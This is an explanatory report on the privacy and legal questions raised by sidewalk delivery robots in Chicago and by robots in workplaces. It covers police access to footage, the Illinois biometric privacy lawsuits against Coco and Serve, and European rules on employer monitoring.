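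In December, Serve extended its service to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, an area with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). La Spata's refusal applies only in his own ward, one of fifty. The council will have to act if it wants the robots to stay after May 2027, and that would be the natural time to set rules on how long the companies may keep video and when they may give it to the police.

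### How Serve's video reached the Los Angeles police

Los Angeles police got video from Serve twice after two men tried to steal one of its robots in Hollywood in February 2023, according to emails that 404 Media obtained through a public records request. In March, the employee who had been piloting the robot remotely emailed an officer a video file as evidence. In July, Serve uploaded camera footage and a letter confirming the robot's cost, this time in response to a subpoena. Police had arrested the men, and a court convicted them.

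404 Media describes the March email as proactive, but Serve said the police had asked for the video. Both could be true if an officer asked in person. Either way, the company sent the first video without a subpoena, which is a formal demand for evidence. A subpoena is usually easier to get than a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, but it leaves a record of what the police asked for.

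Quintana (2023), in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"*, quotes the department's statement that it receives such video only when the robot company is the victim of a crime. A shop owner who caught a thief on camera would also send the police the video, and few people would object. But the statement describes what the police had done by 2023 and does not stop them from asking for more.

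Serve and Coco also wanted closer contact with the police. In 2022, a consultant for Serve asked to meet officers in five neighbourhoods, and officers later visited the company's office. Coco asked for a call about people who blocked its robots or tried to break into them. These are ordinary requests from companies with expensive property on the street. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, asked 404 Media what Serve would do if the police wanted video from a particular area. With enough robots on a street, a detective could ask for video to find out who had walked there on a given night, even if no one had touched a robot.

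In 2023, Serve still used a privacy policy dated April 2021, which dealt mainly with customers. It let the company share information whenever it thought this necessary to protect its property or the public. The section on robots in its notice of 19 October 2026 is stricter. In it, Serve promises to wait for valid legal process before sharing information and, when the law allows, to take reasonable steps to tell the people affected.

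A later section, on how Serve shares information in general, still allows sharing to protect the company's rights, property or safety. An email like the one in March 2023 would break the company's promise if the section on robots takes priority, but could be allowed if the general section does. Serve should say which applies. The promise to tell people is also hard to keep, because Serve says its systems are not designed to identify anyone, and it cannot contact a pedestrian it has not identified.

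### Are the robots worth it?

The companies' main argument is that robots replace cars. Jonas Pierce of Coco told Culver City's council that it makes no sense to send a one-pound burrito less than a mile in a two-ton car. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's fleet in Chicago, asks residents who want no robots at all whether they would be happy for the burrito to come by car. Cars kill pedestrians, and a small robot with a top speed of about 5 miles per hour is very unlikely to.

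How much driving the robots replace is much less clear. In Chicago the two companies logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in 2025. If each of those had replaced a mile by car, they would have saved about as much driving as two or three American cars do in a year. The pilot was small, and Serve had been running for only four months. Connecticut Public (2026) reports that Coco talks of having 10,000 robots, and a fleet of that size could make a real difference to traffic. But some of the food would otherwise have come by bicycle, and some customers would have walked or cooked. Coco's Zach Rash told Axios in 2024 that the robots would complement human drivers, not replace them, which suggests that some robot deliveries are extra ones. The city could ask the companies to estimate how many car trips the robots replace, and publish the estimates.

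The companies also say that cameras make the robots safer, which is a good reason to have cameras but a weaker one to keep the footage. Each Coco robot has five cameras that are always on, CBS News reports, and the company describes its collection of video as "massive and growing". Coco uses the video to develop a model that can navigate without a human. Pedestrians would benefit from better navigation because robots would block sidewalks less often, but they were not asked whether they wanted to help train the model.

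Video can also show what happened in an accident. One man told CBS News that he had stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its flag, and needed stitches. The *Tribune* described what may be the same accident, in which a man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve replied that he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. The robot's video might have settled the dispute, but only Serve had it. The public saw the West Town shelter crash because a nearby construction company had a security camera. A robot's footage is good evidence for an injured person only if the company has to keep it and hand over a copy.

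The strongest objection to the robots is that they can block disabled people. A jogger can step around a robot that has stopped on a narrow sidewalk, but someone in a wheelchair may have to go back to the last kerb ramp and cross the road, and a blind person may not know what is in the way. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires cities to keep their sidewalks accessible, so it isn't up to a company to weigh access against convenience. Better software would help, as would a rule keeping robots off sidewalks too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair to pass, and neither would require the robots to keep any video.

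Residents have had some say, but usually after the robots arrived. Voters elected the council that approved the pilot and can replace it, but that is little help to someone who first learned of the pilot by seeing a robot on the sidewalk. Yariel Diaz of Serve answered the 1st Ward's objections by saying that robot delivery is an option for the customer and "not a mandate". Customers can opt out of it in the apps, but people walking past the robots cannot.

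### The proposals from the Boston workshop

Some standards writers have begun working on rules that many cities could share. On 25 September 2025, officials, companies, planners and others met in Boston to discuss the subject. The organisers were ASTM International, which publishes industrial standards; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency; the Urban Robotics Foundation; and MassRobotics, the robotics centre that hosted the meeting. They worried that cities would end up with a patchwork of rules, or would ban robots in a hurry after an accident.

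The workshop's proposals include:

- registering each robot and marking it so that people can identify it
- setting basic safety standards based on results, not on a particular design
- reporting incidents in a standard form, supported by limited "black box" data
- adapting the rules to the place, the time of day and how crowded it is

Registration would let someone who trips over a robot find out whose it was, and let a city check whether a company has more robots on the street than its permit allows. After Chicago had two shelter crashes in three days, standard reports could have shown how fast each robot was going, whether a remote pilot was steering and what the software had detected. The workshop's model is aviation, where investigators share what they learn from accidents so that other companies can avoid them. At present, Serve may learn nothing from Coco's "internal investigation".

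The "black box" could help or harm privacy, depending on what "limited" means. The equivalent device in a car keeps a few seconds of data on speed, braking and steering around a crash, with no video. A robot could keep similar data and a short video clip, and overwrite everything else. An injured person would then have evidence without the company keeping a month of film of everyone on the street. But if a company keeps the black box data in addition to its usual video, the rule gives it another reason to record. MassRobotics' account does not specify whether the data would include images, how long a company could keep it or who could see it.

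MassRobotics also says little about consent. It recognises that public robots move among people who "have not opted in", and concludes that the robot should adapt to them and not the other way round. This is a good principle for a robot that meets a pram on a narrow sidewalk, but MassRobotics does not extend it to filming. It says robots should make their purpose, status and intent clear, but does not propose that they show when they are recording or that people be able to refuse. Aviation is a poor guide here because pilots take the job knowing there is a recorder in the cockpit. A pedestrian could use a robot's registration number to find out which company had filmed her, but she would still need a way to stop the filming.

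## Does a robot that scans a face collect biometric data?

Companies can generally film people on a Chicago sidewalk, but an Illinois law forbids them to collect scans of face geometry without written consent. Customers sued Coco and Serve under this law in October 2026, and both companies deny the claims. The cases may depend on whether the law covers a scan that cannot identify the person, which the Illinois Supreme Court has not decided.

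### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which had stored the fingerprints of thousands of shoppers who used them to pay. The Act explains that people can change a compromised social security number but not their own bodies. Nobody sued under it until 2015, but people have filed several thousand cases since 2018, according to Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025).

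The Act's biometric identifiers are fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Photographs and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour do not count. Gait is not listed, so a robot that recognised people by it would not be collecting a biometric identifier. The Act also protects "biometric information", meaning any information based on an identifier and used to identify someone.

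Before a private company collects an identifier, it must:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier
2. tell the person in writing why, and for how long
3. receive a written release, meaning informed written consent, which since 2024 can be an electronic signature

This is full consent, so a sign on the robot would not be enough. But an employer may make the release a condition of the job, which leaves workers less free to refuse than customers.

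A company that holds identifiers must publish a schedule for destroying them, and must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell or otherwise profit from them, even if the person agrees. It may pass them on only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a valid warrant or subpoena.

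People can sue a company that violates their rights under the Act, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they need not show any further harm. The Act exempts government bodies and their contractors. A city permit does not make a delivery company a contractor, but if the city hired the company to map broken paving, it might be exempt for that work.

### The lawsuits against Coco and Serve

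Mitchell Breidinger and Barry Schain filed separate lawsuits in Cook County, which includes Chicago, on 9 October 2026. Both suits are proposed class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many if the court allows it.

Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2025 a Coco robot delivered groceries Breidinger had ordered through DoorDash. According to his complaint, he had to stand about a metre from the robot's cameras and LiDAR to enter a PIN in the app, while a remote pilot watched the live video. Schain ordered through Uber Eats, and Serve robots made three deliveries to him, most recently on 4 October 2026. TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization* reports that both men say they had not asked for a robot. Serve's Yariel Diaz had told Chicago residents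 that robot delivery was optional.

What the sensors captured during the deliveries is in dispute. Both men allege that the cameras and LiDAR took three-dimensional measurements of their faces and hands as they collected their orders, and that nobody told them or asked for a release. They also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people on the sidewalk. Breidinger alleges that Coco shares data from its robots with OpenAI for AI training, and Schain that Serve licenses video and LiDAR data to other companies to train their models. Even if true, these data-sharing claims would not show that the shared data contained measurements of anyone's face.

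Oberoi quotes the companies' replies. Carl Hansen of Coco called the lawsuit frivolous and said, "We have not collected biometric data in Chicago", and so had never shared any. Serve said that it "does not use that data to identify individuals" and had not designed its systems to do so or to create biometric profiles. Serve's reply, which is narrower than Coco's, would be a good defence if the Act covers only scans that can identify people, but a poor one if it covers every scan of a face.

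By early December 2026 the press had reported no ruling and no further filing in either case.

### Does the scan have to identify anyone?

Joshua Lewis drove a truck with a Lytx camera that filmed the cab. He alleged that the camera scanned his face geometry to work out what he was doing at the wheel. Lytx asked the court to dismiss the case because Lewis had not properly alleged that anyone used the scan to identify him. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation LLC* (2023), a judge in the Southern District of Illinois refused. She reasoned that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act exists so that people know, before they hand over biometric data, how a company will use it, who will see it and how long the company will keep it.

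The ruling is narrower than it seems, because the judge noted that Lewis had in fact alleged that the system identified him. No appeal court reviewed it. Lytx denied the claims but settled for $4.25 million, according to Willkie (2025).

A year later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a more demanding view in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software found each face in a photograph, cropped and straightened it, and turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature at once. The judges held that a scan counts as a biometric identifier only if it can identify someone. Zellmer lost because nobody could identify him from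 the numbers.

A judge could follow both rulings, although lawyers often set them against each other. Lewis did not have to claim that anyone had used the data to identify him, and Zellmer lost because the data could not identify him. Under *Zellmer*, the Act still covers a scan that could identify a person, even if the company never tries. The conflict is over scans that could not identify anyone. The reasoning in *Lewis* could cover them, and in *Konow v. Brink's* (2024) a federal judge in Chicago expressly rejected the need for identification.

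The *Zellmer* court's account of the technology is open to doubt. Facebook made face signatures to recognise people, and could do so when it had a template to compare them with. It could not recognise Zellmer because it had no template of him. Whether a scan can identify a stranger generally depends on what someone has to compare it with, though perhaps even a company with a better database could not have used Zellmer's signature, since only Facebook's software produced it.

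Ferrero found that the lower courts citing *Zellmer* had all asked whether the company that collected the scan could identify the person scanned. In *Tibbs v. Arlo*, delivery drivers sued a maker of home security cameras over alleged scans of their faces and hands. Their case survived because they had alleged that Arlo itself could identify them. Ferrero argues that it should be enough if anyone could identify the person, since otherwise a company could scan millions of strangers and escape the Act because it did not know their names.

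Illinois judges need not follow *Zellmer*. The law professor Goldman (2024) noted in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that courts do not usually treat the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states, as the leading expert on an Illinois statute. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, could have settled the matter in August 2026 in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, but it assumed without deciding that the face data in that case counted as biometric data.

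Washington, Virginia and Connecticut define biometric data by statute as data "used to identify a specific individual", so a robot that scans faces without identifying anyone does not collect it.

### Point clouds and ordinary video

The Illinois Act excludes photographs, so it probably excludes ordinary video too. Oddly, this leaves a clear picture of the woman with the dog unprotected, while a cloud of laser points in which even her sister would not recognise her might count as a scan of face geometry.

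A LiDAR captures more detail of a face at closer range. If the sensor fires a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.7 degrees vertically, about 30 points would land on a face 15 cm wide and 20 cm high at five metres, which is too few to make out a nose. At one metre, about 700 points would land on the face, and the outline of the brow, nose and chin might begin to show, although sensors of this kind are typically off by a centimetre or more on each point.

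The angle also matters, because if the sensor sat 80 cm above the ground and could see no more than 22.5 degrees upwards, a standing adult's face would be out of view at anything closer than about two metres. A customer might bring his face into view by bending over the compartment. His hands would come closer, but they would be moving and holding a bag, while the scanners employers use for clocking in measure a hand held in a fixed position. So Breidinger's claim that he stood a metre away does not settle whether the robot measured his face. The specifications of Coco's sensors and a sample of its stored data would be much better evidence.

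The table applies the three readings of the Act to what a robot might store.

| What the robot stores | Every face scan counts | Someone must be able to identify the person | The company must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A few points on a passer-by's face | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A detailed scan of a customer's face | Covered | Covered if detailed enough | Covered if the company can link it to the order |
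| A detailed scan of a passer-by's face | Covered | Covered if detailed enough | Usually not covered |

Under the strictest reading, customers have a better case than bystanders because a company may hold their names, addresses and orders. The Chicago plaintiffs allege a link between face scans and such records. A bystander has usually given the company none of this information.

Software can also turn video into a scan. Drawing a box around a pedestrian does not measure a face, and neither did the first stage of Facebook's process, which only found and cropped faces. Making a template to match one face to another clearly does measure a face. A robot that checks people's eyes to judge whether they have noticed the robot falls somewhere in between. Ferrero compares software that checks whether truck drivers' eyes are closed to object detection, which she would leave outside the Act. But in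 *Hartman v. Meta*, a judge let a case about Meta's face filters proceed because even estimating the positions of facial features could plausibly identify someone.

### What three deliveries could cost Serve

The Act sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. Schain's three deliveries show how much the total depends on what counts as one violation.

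In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. The law firm Troutman wrote that year that the ruling vastly increased the damages a company might face. In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover for it once.

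| Schain's claim for collection, if he proved it | Negligent | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment, one face scan per delivery | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| After the amendment | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| After the amendment, if face and hand count separately | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The old rule would have worked especially badly for robots. A LiDAR commonly turns ten times a second, so a lawyer could have counted 300 scans in a 30-second pickup and claimed $900,000 for three pickups, even if Serve had only been negligent.

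Schain's claim could still exceed $1,000. Face and hand geometry are different identifiers, and he might argue that a camera and a LiDAR are different collection methods. Unlawful sharing is a separate violation, with one recovery for each company that received the data.

In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the BIPA amendment to lawsuits that were already pending when it passed, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. Retroactivity makes no difference to customers in Chicago, where delivery robots arrived only after the amendment. Judges may also be free to award less than the fixed sums, and Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether Seventh Circuit Finds Damages Limitation Retroactive* (2026) cites support for this reading in the same ruling.

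Most cases settle for less. The truck drivers in the Lytx case were due about $650 to $850 each, according to FreightWaves' *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*. Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) lists a $47.5 million settlement for at least 150,000 people whose images a company had run through face recognition, or at most $317 each before costs. Another settlement, for $8.75 million, covered about 660,000 Illinois students, or about $13 each.

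These fixed damages would not worry a delivery company if only a few hundred customers could claim them, but they would come to $100 million if a court found that its fleet had negligently scanned 100,000 pedestrians.

### Why passers-by are the hard case

Getting a release from customers is easy. When Uber Eats or DoorDash assigns a robot, the app could show a notice, and the customer could sign it or ask for a human courier.

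The company can't do this with the woman walking her dog, because it would have to reach her before the robot scanned her, give her written notice of the purpose and storage period, and get her signature. If she refused, the robot would have to avoid scanning her. So if every scan of a face counts under the Act, and a LiDAR sweep is such a scan, the Act comes close to forbidding delivery robots with LiDAR on any street with people.

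Meta had persuaded a lower court that this kind of result was absurd. The judge thought Facebook could not possibly get consent from every stranger caught on camera, and concluded that the Act did not protect people who had no relationship with the company. The Ninth Circuit rejected that conclusion because the Act protects "a person's or a customer's" identifiers, so it must protect people who are not customers. Zellmer lost only because his face signature could not identify him.

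Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* argues that the Act should not apply when the technology cannot identify the person, and notes that courts which agree have in effect limited the Act to cases where a company could comply. Exempting such technology is sensible, but the impossibility of compliance is a bad reason to do it. A company that ran face recognition on every pedestrian in the Loop could not collect releases either, and the Act ought to prevent exactly that kind of scanning. Legislators sometimes require consent knowing that the practical effect will be a ban.

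A better reason is that the legislature was worried about data that can single a person out for life. Thirty laser points on a face cannot do that, and treating them as a fingerprint would make it unlawful for a robot to sense a pedestrian in order to avoid her. Ferrero's version of the test seems the fairest to bystanders. It would allow crude sensing but protect a stranger from a detailed face scan, even if the company scanning her did not know who she was. Its weakness is that the answer can change, because data that nobody can match to a person today may be easy to match in five years. A company that keeps detailed scans for a long time therefore puts the people it scanned at risk, as well as its own money.

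### Can a company avoid the problem by not measuring faces?

A robot can avoid walking into someone without measuring the shape of their face. Software can represent a pedestrian as an upright cylinder with a position, a height and a speed, and the Act excludes height from its identifiers. Once the robot had located the person, the company could discard any laser points above shoulder height and not run software that measures facial features. The robot would then have to estimate whether a person had noticed it from the direction of her body or walk, which is less reliable than watching her eyes.

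Measuring faces carries some legal risk even if the robot deletes the result at once. The Ninth Circuit left open whether creating a face signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. The Illinois Supreme Court has defined "capture" as to take, seize or catch, which a company could do in a fraction of a second. Blurring faces on the robot before storage is safer, provided the software only finds the faces and does not measure them.

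A company might also hope to avoid the Act by keeping the scans on the robot. Samsung won its case because its photo app made face templates on customers' own phones, and the customers had not plausibly alleged that Samsung could use them. The Seventh Circuit held that the Act applies only to companies with some control over the biometric data. The judges compared Samsung to a firm that sells an optical drawing aid but does not control the portraits its customers draw.

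Coco and Serve run their robots themselves, so in the judges' comparison they would be the ones drawing the portraits. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, which represented Meta in *Zellmer*, accept in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that companies will probably need another defence if scans reach their servers or they can access the data. Samsung's argument would work better for a manufacturer that sells a household robot and never sees what it records.

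The ruling may still help Coco and Serve at the start of their cases. Samsung's privacy policy said the company "may collect" biometrics, and the judges found this too vague to show that Samsung had collected the plaintiffs' face data. The Chicago plaintiffs will also need specific facts about what the robots measure, which are hard to get before a court orders the companies to disclose them. Cook County judges do not have to follow the federal court's reading of Illinois law, but federal judges in Illinois do, and the companies may try to move the cases to federal court.

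The Act also limits any opt-out that relies on recognising the faces of people who refused. The company would need a written release from everyone whose face the robot checked, including people who had never heard of the opt-out.

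## What may an employer record through robots at work?

Illinois lets an employer make a biometric release a condition of the job, so a warehouse worker there may have to choose between signing and leaving. European data protection authorities would not usually accept her signature as consent. Yet employers in both the United States and Europe can record a good deal through robots without workers' agreement. How much they can record depends mainly on what they use the recordings for.

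### Why a worker's consent is weak

A worker who refuses to be filmed may fear for her shifts, her promotion or her job, even if nobody threatens her. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give workplace camera observation as an example of something employees could hardly consent to freely. The board concludes that employers should not rely on consent for most data about staff. Its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, took the same view in its *WP29 opinion on data processing at work* and applied it to freelancers as well as to people with an employment contract.

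The board allows an exception if refusing has no bad consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and anyone who does not want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. A warehouse could do the same for a two-day robot demonstration by offering its order pickers the same work in another hall. It couldn't do this for robots that run in every aisle for years, because it would have no other hall to move the pickers to.

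Asking workers for consent can backfire. The Greek data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC for relying on its staff's consent (Blake Morgan, *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent*). According to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*, the authority's view was that once a person withdraws consent, the employer may not continue on a different legal ground. If one of 200 warehouse workers withdrew her consent, the employer would therefore have to stop using her data immediately, even though its robots could not drive past her without sensing her.

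European employers therefore use legal grounds other than consent. They need some data to carry out the employment contract, such as the hours they have to pay for, and the law requires them to record some accidents. For most of what a robot senses, they will rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against workers' rights. National Law Review's *EU Article 29 Working Party Releases Extensive GDPR Guidance* says employers should ask whether the processing is necessary, fair to employees, proportionate and transparent.

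This protects workers from giving meaningless consent, but it also takes away their individual veto. A worker can still object to the recording, and the employer must then justify it. In several European countries, the veto belongs to a works council, an elected body that represents the staff of a company or site.

### Three groups on the same floor

A factory's self-driving cart may record the shift leader who sends it out, the machine operator beside its route, an outside electrician and a visiting lorry driver, but their situations differ.

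Staff who work with a robot are the easiest to identify because they log in. A robot cart's software, for example, can record who sent the cart, who overrode a stop and when. The employer has a good reason to keep the name of someone who switched off a safety function, but less reason to record how many seconds a shift leader takes to answer the cart's requests. These workers usually get training, so they at least know what the machine does and whom to ask about it.

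The machine operator is one of the **staff who only share the floor**. He never logs in to the cart, but his employer knows from the roster who stands at his machine, so even a LiDAR outline there is information about him. If the cart passes every ten minutes, it senses him 48 times in an eight-hour shift. He is exposed more than anyone else in the building, yet he may have had no training about the cart. He also can't avoid it, as the woman walking her dog could by changing streets, because his employer decides where he stands.

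**Visitors and contractors** resemble passers-by, except that they have come to do a job. A lorry driver must enter the yard to unload. An electrician can refuse to be recorded, but his boss might then lose the contract. Neither attends staff meetings or reads the company's intranet, so the factory has to tell them about the recording at the gate, in a language they understand. Employers do overlook people like them. Amazon's French logistics company did not contest findings that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policy, or that its information about video surveillance in two warehouses was inadequate, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

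### What employers want the recordings for

Safety is the best reason to record. If robot carts keep braking hard at the same corner, the employer can move a rack or hang a mirror before anyone gets hurt. To do this, the employer needs to know where and when the carts braked, but seldom who was there.

Recordings are also evidence of how an accident happened, and an injured worker needs access to them as much as an injured pedestrian does. If a cart runs over the machine operator's foot, he might need the video more than his employer does, because the company can more easily blame him than a cart it has just bought.

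Maintenance engineers want the sensor readings from just before a fault so they can find causes such as a dirty lens or a worn wheel. They can usually do this without images of people's faces. When the logs go to the manufacturer, as they can with Boston Dynamics' robots, people outside the company may also see footage of staff.

Unions mostly object to what employers might do with the data later. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial unions, warns that humanoids and other AI-driven machines could bring more surveillance and "algorithmic control replacing worker voice". Sebastian Klocker of the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB discusses software that reports on how employees use AI in *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026). He argues that people should look especially closely when companies insist that a tool is not meant for checking on individuals.

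Employers reply that the law already deals with this. BIA's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion* sets out the view of the employers on the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups. They accept that AI may increase monitoring and stress, but would rather address this through training and talks with unions than through new rules. They are right that data protection law already forbids much of what unions fear. But that law works badly when workers do not know what a machine keeps, and the people recorded in a robot's log cannot see it.

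### When a safety log becomes a performance record

Suppose a warehouse robot logs each time it slows down or stops for a person. One entry records that at 10:42 in aisle 14, a person was standing 1.8 metres ahead and the robot waited 95 seconds. The entry contains no name or picture. The safety manager uses the log to find the aisles where people and robots get in each other's way.

The warehouse's handheld scanners record which picker is in which aisle. Anyone who compares that record with the robot's can see that the person in aisle 14 was, say, Marta, and that she stood still for at least 95 seconds. Repeating this for every other entry gives the employer a list of who pauses, where and for how long, although it never installed a system to measure pauses.

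The list may be badly wrong. Marta might have been reading a label, waiting for a colleague to bring stock or standing still to let the robot pass. The robot also sees her only when it drives by. Suppose it passes her 48 times in an eight-hour shift and finds her standing still nine times. A manager who concludes that she stands still for 19% of the shift, or 90 minutes, could be far off. If each pass is treated as a random sample, nine out of 48 is consistent with a total of about 37 to 143 minutes.

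Keeping the log for longer gives the manager a more precise estimate, which is worse for Marta. After 20 shifts at the same rate, the robot has passed her 960 times, and the range narrows to between 78 and 102 minutes. One day's entries show almost nothing about her work, but a month's entries measure her time fairly precisely, though they still don't show why she was standing there.

| What the employer does with the log | Does it need names? | What the log has become |
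|---|---|---|
| Counts stops in each aisle | No | Safety data |
| Opens the entries around one collision | Yes, for those involved | Accident evidence |
| Lists pauses by worker | Yes, for everyone | Performance monitoring |
| Warns the workers with the longest pauses | Yes | Performance monitoring with consequences |

A robot's log becomes performance monitoring when the employer sorts it by person and there is no accident to investigate. This is true even if no one has been disciplined yet, because workers who know that such a list exists will start to hurry. Hurrying near robots is dangerous, which also gives the employer a reason not to make the list.

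If the log shows that one worker keeps stepping in front of moving robots, naming him may prevent an injury. The employer could reasonably open his entries to retrain him, as long as the search starts from dangerous events and not from pauses. Using the same entries to dismiss him would be much harder to defend as a safety measure.

The employer can avoid most of the trouble when it sets up the log. The safety manager does not need the scanner records, so the employer can keep them separate from the log and limit who may combine the two. After a few days, it can also turn the log entries into totals for each aisle and delete the originals, except those around an accident.

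### The Amazon France ruling

The nearest European precedent concerns scanners in Amazon's warehouses, which the French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected in November 2019. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), on a French government website, reports that the CNIL found the scanner system "excessively intrusive" because it recorded and timed each worker's activity and breaks. The CNIL worried that workers might have to justify every pause.

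On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The judges accepted three indicators that the CNIL had rejected:

- One flagged items that a worker had scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them on shelves, which could mean a mistake.
- Another showed when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes.
- The last covered idle time just before and after scheduled breaks.

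The judges thought these went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required. But they agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days without showing that it needed each of them for that long. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) summarises the fault as keeping the indicators for a single period regardless of their different purposes.

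The judges let Amazon measure inactivity partly because its idle indicator ignored pauses shorter than ten minutes, so the ruling is weaker support for an employer who logs Marta's 95-second stops. The scanner was also a tool the worker used for the task, and everyone knew it counted scans. The part of the ruling on storage is more useful for robots. An employer has to justify the storage period for each kind of data separately, so it could keep the entries around a collision for months and still have to delete the rest within days.

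### The Human Rights Court on secret monitoring

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 countries, including Britain and others outside the EU. Its two main rulings on monitoring at work concern messages and hidden cameras.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a sales engineer had used a work messaging account for private chats, some of them with his fiancée and his brother. His employer read the messages and dismissed him. The court held by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had not protected his private life. It said that judges should ask:

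1. whether the employer told workers beforehand that it might monitor them, and how
2. how far the monitoring went
3. whether the employer had a legitimate reason
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked
5. what the monitoring led to for the worker
6. whether there were adequate safeguards

The list of pauses would do badly on most of these, particularly if the employer had described the robot as a machine for moving boxes.

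In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager noticed losses that reached more than €24,000 in one month. He told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the exits, but not about the hidden ones at the checkouts. The hidden cameras ran for ten days and showed staff helping to steal goods, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people. The court found no violation, by 14 votes to 3, because the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct and the filming was limited in time and place. It warned that a slight suspicion would not justify secret filming. An employer therefore cannot use the case to defend a robot that secretly films everyone for months in the hope of catching a thief.

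The court also said that how much privacy workers can expect depends on where they are. They can expect a great deal in toilets and changing rooms, much in a closed office, and clearly less in places that colleagues or customers can see. A checkout camera stays in one of these places, but a cleaning robot could pass through all of them, so what the employer may record with it would change from room to room.

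### Works councils

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives a works council a say before an employer introduces technical devices intended to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A robot that logs where people stand is almost certainly covered. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a board decision risks a court order to stop.

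The German rule therefore applies well before anyone sorts the log by person. The works council can ask the employer to leave names out of the log, to ban combining it with the scanner records, and to have a council member present whenever a manager opens the entries after an accident. It may also bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. Relying on the works council is much better than relying on individual consent, because its members are protected against dismissal and can take weeks to read the technical documents.

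In December 2024 the CJEU held, in a case about a German company's personnel software, that works agreements must comply with the GDPR and that courts may review them fully. So a works council could not bind employees to unnecessary recording, even in return for a pay rise.

Austria also requires a works agreement for monitoring that touches on human dignity. ÖGB's examples are video surveillance, GPS tracking and work tools that record performance. Austrian employers without a works council need each worker's consent instead, which brings back the weakness of individual consent that the works agreement was meant to avoid. Many small warehouses in both countries have no council because staff must first elect one.

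### Which parts of the EU AI Act apply now

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others that it classes as high-risk. The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | In force, unchanged |
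| Duties for high-risk AI in employment, including telling workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the dates and explains that AI built into machinery, including robots, now falls mainly under the EU's machinery rules. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly, and industriAll Europe fears that some high-impact uses will escape strict oversight as a result.

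#### The duty to inform workers

*Article 26* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires an employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, but probably not AI that only steers a cart around them, after the change for machinery. So the duty may not cover the cart that senses the machine operator 48 times a shift, but it would cover AI software that used the cart's data to rank him. It would not apply to a manager who sorted the log in an ordinary spreadsheet, because that does not involve AI.

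Workers are entitled to notice before December 2027. The GDPR already requires it, and the European Commission's *Recital 92* makes clear that the AI Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) also describes the GDPR rule on decisions made by a computer alone, under which an employer generally cannot let software dismiss Marta without a person deciding.

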